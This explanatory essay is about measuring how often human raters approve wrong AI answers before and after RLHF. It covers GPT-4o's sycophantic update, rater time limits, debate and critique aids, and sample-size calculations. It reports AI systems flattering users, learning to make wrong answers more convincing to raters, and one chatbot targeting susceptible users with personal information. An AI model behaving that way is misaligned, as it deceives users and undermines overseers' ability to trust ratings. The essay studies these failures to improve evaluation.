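The expert testers had misgivings, but some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but hadn't explicitly included it in this hands-on testing. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

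OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and then withdrew the update. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally. Memory could give a model the kind of personal information that Williams and colleagues' chatbot used to target susceptible users, but OpenAI didn't report this happening.

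Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, lists the checks that OpenAI described: public and private tests of ability, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations, and A/B tests of how long users stayed and whether they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The company therefore measured approval among real users, but measured some kinds of correctness on separate test questions. None of these checks measured how often people approved wrong answers before and after the update.

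An A/B test already provides much of the data needed to compare how often users approve wrong answers from the old and new models, because similar users rate both over the same period. But it doesn't identify which of the rated answers were wrong. OpenAI could take a random sample of rated answers from each model, have experts identify the wrong ones without seeing the ratings, and calculate what share of those had received a thumbs-up. Many users may not click either thumb, so the result would describe only those who do, and the comparison could mislead if the new model changed who clicked.

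## Raters, time limits and comparison groups

Researchers who design their own study can choose who rates the outputs, which a company running an A/B test on its users cannot do. They can also choose how long the raters get and which models to compare. Any of these choices can create or hide a rise in false approvals.

### What a time limit measures

Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes with passages that take about 15 minutes to read. Anyone would make mistakes at that pace, so the time limit may have created the weakness the study reported. The limit can't explain the rise by itself, because it was the same for both versions of the model, but the rise might shrink or disappear if raters had more time.

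Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) studied a similar question with pictures in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs so that ten image classifiers would mislabel them, for example by mistaking a cat for a dog, and then showed the photographs to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each. People chose between two labels, and on average they made more mistakes with the altered photographs than with the originals.

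Elsayed and colleagues needed a true label for each altered picture before they could count these choices as mistakes. They used the label that people had given the original, and kept the alterations small enough that someone with unlimited time would still give the same label. They were therefore checking hurried human judgments against unhurried ones, as Wen and colleagues did in their reading task. They point out that a study of people with no time limit would need a better source of true labels than people looking at pictures.

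The researchers showed the pictures so briefly to make the effect of the alterations visible. People make some mistakes at that speed even with unaltered photographs, which makes a small additional effect easier to detect. A brief glimpse also leaves the brain little time for its slower feedback processes, so it probably works more like an image classifier. The result shows that altered pictures can mislead hurried people, but the typical altered picture did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

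For a study of RLHF, the right limit depends on whose ratings matter. Anonymous users who compare chatbots may spend a minute on each answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, report that contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's training data took a median of about 50 minutes to review a piece of code. A single limit can't represent both groups, and it can't show whether extra time would solve the problem. These invented false approval rates show why:

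| Time per answer | Before training | After training, if time exposes the tricks | After training, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 minutes | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 15 minutes | 25% | 27% | 45% |
| 1 hour | 10% | 10% | 30% |

A study that gave raters only three minutes would find a 20-point rise in both cases. In one case, developers could almost eliminate the rise by paying raters for 15 minutes. In the other, raters catch more mistakes with more time, but the trained model's mistakes are still harder to catch. A study that gave raters only 30 seconds would find no rise, because they couldn't read enough to judge either version.

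More time may also help less than we expect. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims.

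These freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Ten other people, who did the same research without seeing an AI's answer, averaged 73%. So if a study finds that false approvals persist after 20 minutes, the model's argument may be hard to refute, or raters may have stopped looking for reasons to reject it. Having some raters research the question before they see the model's answer would help separate these explanations.

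### Pay, skill and screening

Wen and colleagues' pay scheme for programs gave raters a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, avoided this by scoring judges with a formula that rewards honesty:

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

Here $p$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of extra rounds of argument the judge requested. A judge who is 70% sure can expect to score −0.88 by reporting 70% and −2.00 by reporting 99%. The judges competed for the best average score, but their hourly wage did not depend on their scores.

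The second part of the formula penalizes judges for extra rounds instead of setting a fixed limit. Researchers could likewise penalize raters for extra minutes and record how long they choose to spend on outputs from before and after training.

There is little evidence on whether paying raters for accuracy makes them more accurate. In an earlier study of 192 people, Recchia and colleagues told half of them they could earn a £6 bonus. The offer had no significant effect on accuracy, but the bonus depended on whether an AI model could improve by imitating how they questioned it, and nobody earned the bonus. In the study with 20 minutes of research, people who joined in the second wave could earn $15 for each correct answer. Among those who received GPT-4's answer and no other help, accuracy was 74% in both waves. This is also weak evidence, because the researchers changed the instructions at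 the same time.

The raters' skill could matter more. Of the ten people who worked without an AI's answer, two got 90% and 88% of the questions right, better than any of the 106 who had seen one, while two others got only 50% and 58%. With so few raters, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task, the result can depend heavily on who takes part.

Experience doesn't guarantee that raters will catch mistakes. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code, yet they caught fewer deliberately inserted bugs than AI models did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with some Python libraries. The researchers' AI critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

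Screening affects which population a study represents. Wen and colleagues removed people who agreed with whatever the model argued, which makes sense for a study of a company's trained and tested raters. In a study of ratings from the public, the same rule would remove the people who are easiest to mislead. Researchers can report the rate with and without the excluded raters, as long as they let everyone finish. They should also fix their exclusion rules in advance, as Recchia and colleagues did for their first study, so that they can't choose the rule that gives the most striking result.

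### Debates and written critiques

If false approvals rise because raters miss mistakes, they should rise less when raters get help. The main experiments on such help show how much it can improve people's judgment, though they did not compare outputs from before and after RLHF.

Michael and colleagues tested debate on *QuALITY* questions with judges who had not read the story. Two people who had read it argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations that software confirmed were genuine. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate had no advantage over a single adviser. However, the 2024 study that supplied Wen and colleagues' task-specific ratings did find an advantage for debate between AI models.

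In these experiments, the judges couldn't read the source, so they relied on the debaters to learn what was in it. Wen and colleagues' raters could check the passage themselves and might gain less from debate. The single adviser is also unusually bad. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, but a real model picks its own answer and may be right most of the time. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people given more elaborate help did better than people who simply saw the answer a leading model had chosen.

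Their own first study comes closer to measuring false approvals. People discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which initially answered three of them correctly. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both options. This did not improve their overall accuracy, but they were right more often on the question the model had got wrong ($p < 0.001$). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that arguments for both sides can reduce false approvals even when average accuracy hardly changes.

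Newer experiments use factual questions on which people may already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that judges of COVID-19 claims became 6.9% more accurate after a debate and 1.3% less accurate after hearing a single adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each person judged only one topic, so one debate couldn't affect their verdict on another. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but stayed about the same with a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

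Debate's advantage over a single adviser is less certain than it appears from these figures. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the other group about 80. With groups this small, chance could easily produce the 9-point difference in final accuracy. The debate group improved significantly, but it started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve.

McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques that point out bugs in code. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than the AI did alone. The study measured the quality of reviews instead of decisions to accept or reject a program, so it gives no false approval rate. An imaginary bug could persuade a rater to reject a correct program. Studies of assistance therefore have to report the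 correct approval rate too, because a critic that reports bugs in every program could otherwise look successful.

### Raters who don't notice that their choice has changed

Much of what we know about why raters approved wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study comes from the raters' written explanations. Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about such explanations. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. In four of the 20 trials, the next page labelled the response they had rejected as their choice and asked why they preferred it. In 91% of these trials, their explanation didn't mention that this was the response they had rejected.

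One participant chose an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, the "morning star". The next page showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet. The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

The experiment does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one response, so participants had to remember what they had read, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. In total, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine people who objected to none of them at the time but described the trick in a later questionnaire. Ordinary rating software doesn't swap people's choices, so the 91% is not an error rate for RLHF data.

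The study was also about preferences, and a rater who checks a program against a test has a stronger basis for judgment than one who slightly prefers one paragraph to another. But if people can give plausible reasons for a choice they never made, the reasons raters give for approving a wrong answer may not be what persuaded them. Researchers who think that invented statistics mislead raters should remove the statistics from some answers and measure whether approval falls.

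### Comparison groups

A rise in false approvals has several possible explanations, and each needs its own comparison.

| Comparison | Explanation it can test |
|---|---|
| The model before training | Raters approve many wrong answers anyway |
| The same model trained on true correctness | Reinforcement learning makes outputs harder to check, whatever it rewards |
| The same model trained on a reward unrelated to approval | Any large change in the model's style has this effect |
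| Raters who see no argument | The questions themselves lead people to the wrong answer |
| Raters unlike those who supplied the training ratings | Training exploits habits peculiar to one group |
| A check of what the model and the reward could see | The model had no way to learn the right answer |

Wen and colleagues used the first two. For the reading task, a better version of the second would reward a convincing argument only when the answer is right.

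They had no model trained on an unrelated reward for comparison. Elsayed and colleagues' picture study included a good equivalent of that control. The alterations might have caused mistakes just by making the photographs harder to see, so the researchers also showed upright photographs with the same alterations flipped upside down. This added the same amount of visual noise, but the noise no longer matched the picture. People made fewer mistakes with these photographs than with the properly altered ones, so noise could not explain the whole effect.

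For RLHF, researchers could shuffle the reward model's scores among the answers before training on them. The model would receive the same range of rewards, but they would have nothing to do with approval. Training a new reward model on shuffled human choices would be riskier. When Wu trained reward models on labels with half of them reversed, which left no information about preferences, their scores still tended to rise with response length (a rank correlation of 0.39). A language model trained on that supposedly random reward might learn to write longer answers, which could affect approval.

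Raters who see the question, the passage and the options but no argument provide a better baseline than guessing. Wen and colleagues kept the most tempting wrong option for each question, so hurried readers might choose it more than half the time even without an argument for it. If 60% of them did, a false approval rate of 65% after training would mean that the model's argument had added little, but if only 40% did, the same rate would mean that the argument was misleading people. This comparison is not possible for programs, because raters would have nothing to judge without the program.

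The group that supplies the training ratings should usually be different from the group that evaluates the outputs. For programming, Wen and colleagues based their simulated rater on a pilot study of their own participants, who mostly relied on simple tests, so the result doesn't show that the trained model's programs would mislead people who check code differently, such as by reading it line by line. Adding a group of people who check code differently would test whether the programs mislead them too.

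Researchers can do the last check before training and without raters, by giving a strong model exactly the text that the trained model will receive and measuring how many questions it can answer. They can also test how often the reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one. This would probably have revealed the cut passages in the reading experiment before anyone rated an answer.

### Which wrong answers to compare

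Wen and colleagues compare only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If training improves the model, these are mostly the harder questions, so the comparison can exaggerate or hide the effect of training.

Suppose a model is wrong on 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Training corrects 40 of the easy answers and none of the hard ones. It also makes wrong answers to hard questions more convincing, so raters approve 80% of them instead of 60%. Raters approve 20% of wrong answers to easy questions both before and after training.

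| Questions counted | $f$ before | $f$ after | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that each version got wrong | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Those that both versions got wrong | 53% | 70% | 17 |
| The original mix of easy and hard | 40% | 50% | 10 |

The 30-point figure is misleading as a measure of persuasiveness because it also reflects a change in which questions the model gets wrong. The 17-point figure is correct for the questions that remain wrong, five sixths of which are hard. For the last row, researchers measure the rate separately for easy and hard questions, then combine the rates using the original proportions of each. The result is smaller than 17 points because training made no difference to the rate on easy questions. If raters already approved nearly all wrong answers to hard questions before training, a comparison limited mainly to hard questions might instead hide a large effect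 on the easy ones.

The rule also leaves out questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards. If the model is right half the time both before and after training, and its choices in the two rounds are unrelated, these are a quarter of all questions and half of the trained model's wrong answers. They could be important because they include any cases where training replaced a correct answer with a more persuasive wrong one. Researchers can report them separately, but have no wrong answer from the earlier model to compare them with.

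One solution is to have each version answer every question several times and compare wrong answers on the questions where both versions produce at least one. This keeps more of the easy questions, but some of the answers will be mistakes the model rarely makes. Another is to tell both versions to argue for the wrong option, as in the debate experiments. Every question then produces a matched pair, but the study measures how well the model can mislead people on request, not how misleading its own mistakes are.

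The choice of items can even determine whether there seems to be an effect. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examines reports that people tend to agree with image classifiers' labels for images designed to fool the classifiers. The agreement depended on the images and on the labels people could choose from, and it fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for these and other details. A study of RLHF should therefore draw its questions at random or by a rule fixed in advance, rather than pick the answers that look most deceptive.

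### How many ratings a study needs

Suppose raters judge 100 wrong answers from each version of a model and approve 40% before training and 60% after. If every rating is independent, the 95% interval for the rise is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.14$$

The true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 points. This range is enough to conclude that false approvals rose, but too wide to estimate by how much. It also accounts only for chance, not for differences between the conditions being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction for attack success rates, where more data makes a rate more precise but can't correct a comparison between unlike conditions.

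Smaller effects need many more ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $f_1$ to $f_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers that raters must judge from each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[f_1(1-f_1) + f_2(1-f_2)]}{(f_2 - f_1)^2}$$

This gives about 94 for a rise from 40% to 60%, so Wen and colleagues' samples were about the right size for the effects they found. It gives about 385 for a rise from 40% to 50%, so a study of their size would usually miss a 10-point increase. An increase of that size would matter a great deal to a company that relies on ratings.

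Ratings from the same person are not fully independent, because some people approve more readily than others. If each rater judges $m$ answers and the correlation between two of the same rater's ratings is $\rho$, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 25 ratings each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.2, so the study needs about 850 ratings per version, from 34 people. If each person gave 100 ratings, it would need about 2,300. With five ratings each, it would need about 460, but from 92 people. Recruiting more raters is therefore usually better than asking each one for more ratings.

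This kind of clustering appears in Wu's data. If each swap had an independent 91% chance of going unmentioned, about 34 of the 50 participants would have missed all four. In fact, 39 did, so some people were better than others at noticing.

These calculations assume that each rater sees only one version of the model. If every rater instead judges an equal number of answers from both versions, in random order, a lenient rater raises both rates, and the effect mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The required number then drops back towards 385, unless raters differ a lot in how strongly the trained model's answers affect them.

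Questions cause a similar problem. Ten people who judge the same 40 answers produce 400 ratings, but if a few answers are especially convincing, all ten people will tend to approve them. In Recchia and colleagues' study with online research, questions differed about three times as much as people did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on a log-odds scale). Researchers therefore need many questions as well as many raters, and an analysis that accounts for variation in both.

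Researchers can directly compare the false approval rates of the versions trained on approval, on correctness and on an unrelated reward, because all three start from the same model. Detecting a 10-point difference between two of them takes the same 385 independent ratings per version, so the work need not double with each added comparison group.

Raters also have to see correct answers, or they would soon learn to reject everything. If half the answers are correct, getting 850 ratings of wrong answers for each version takes 1,700 ratings, or 3,400 to compare two versions. At three minutes each, the ratings would take 170 hours, slightly more than the 150 hours in Wen and colleagues' whole experiment. At 20 minutes each, they would take more than 1,100 hours. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers answered 5,088 questions at about that pace, which comes to roughly 1,700 hours and at least $89,000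 in pay.
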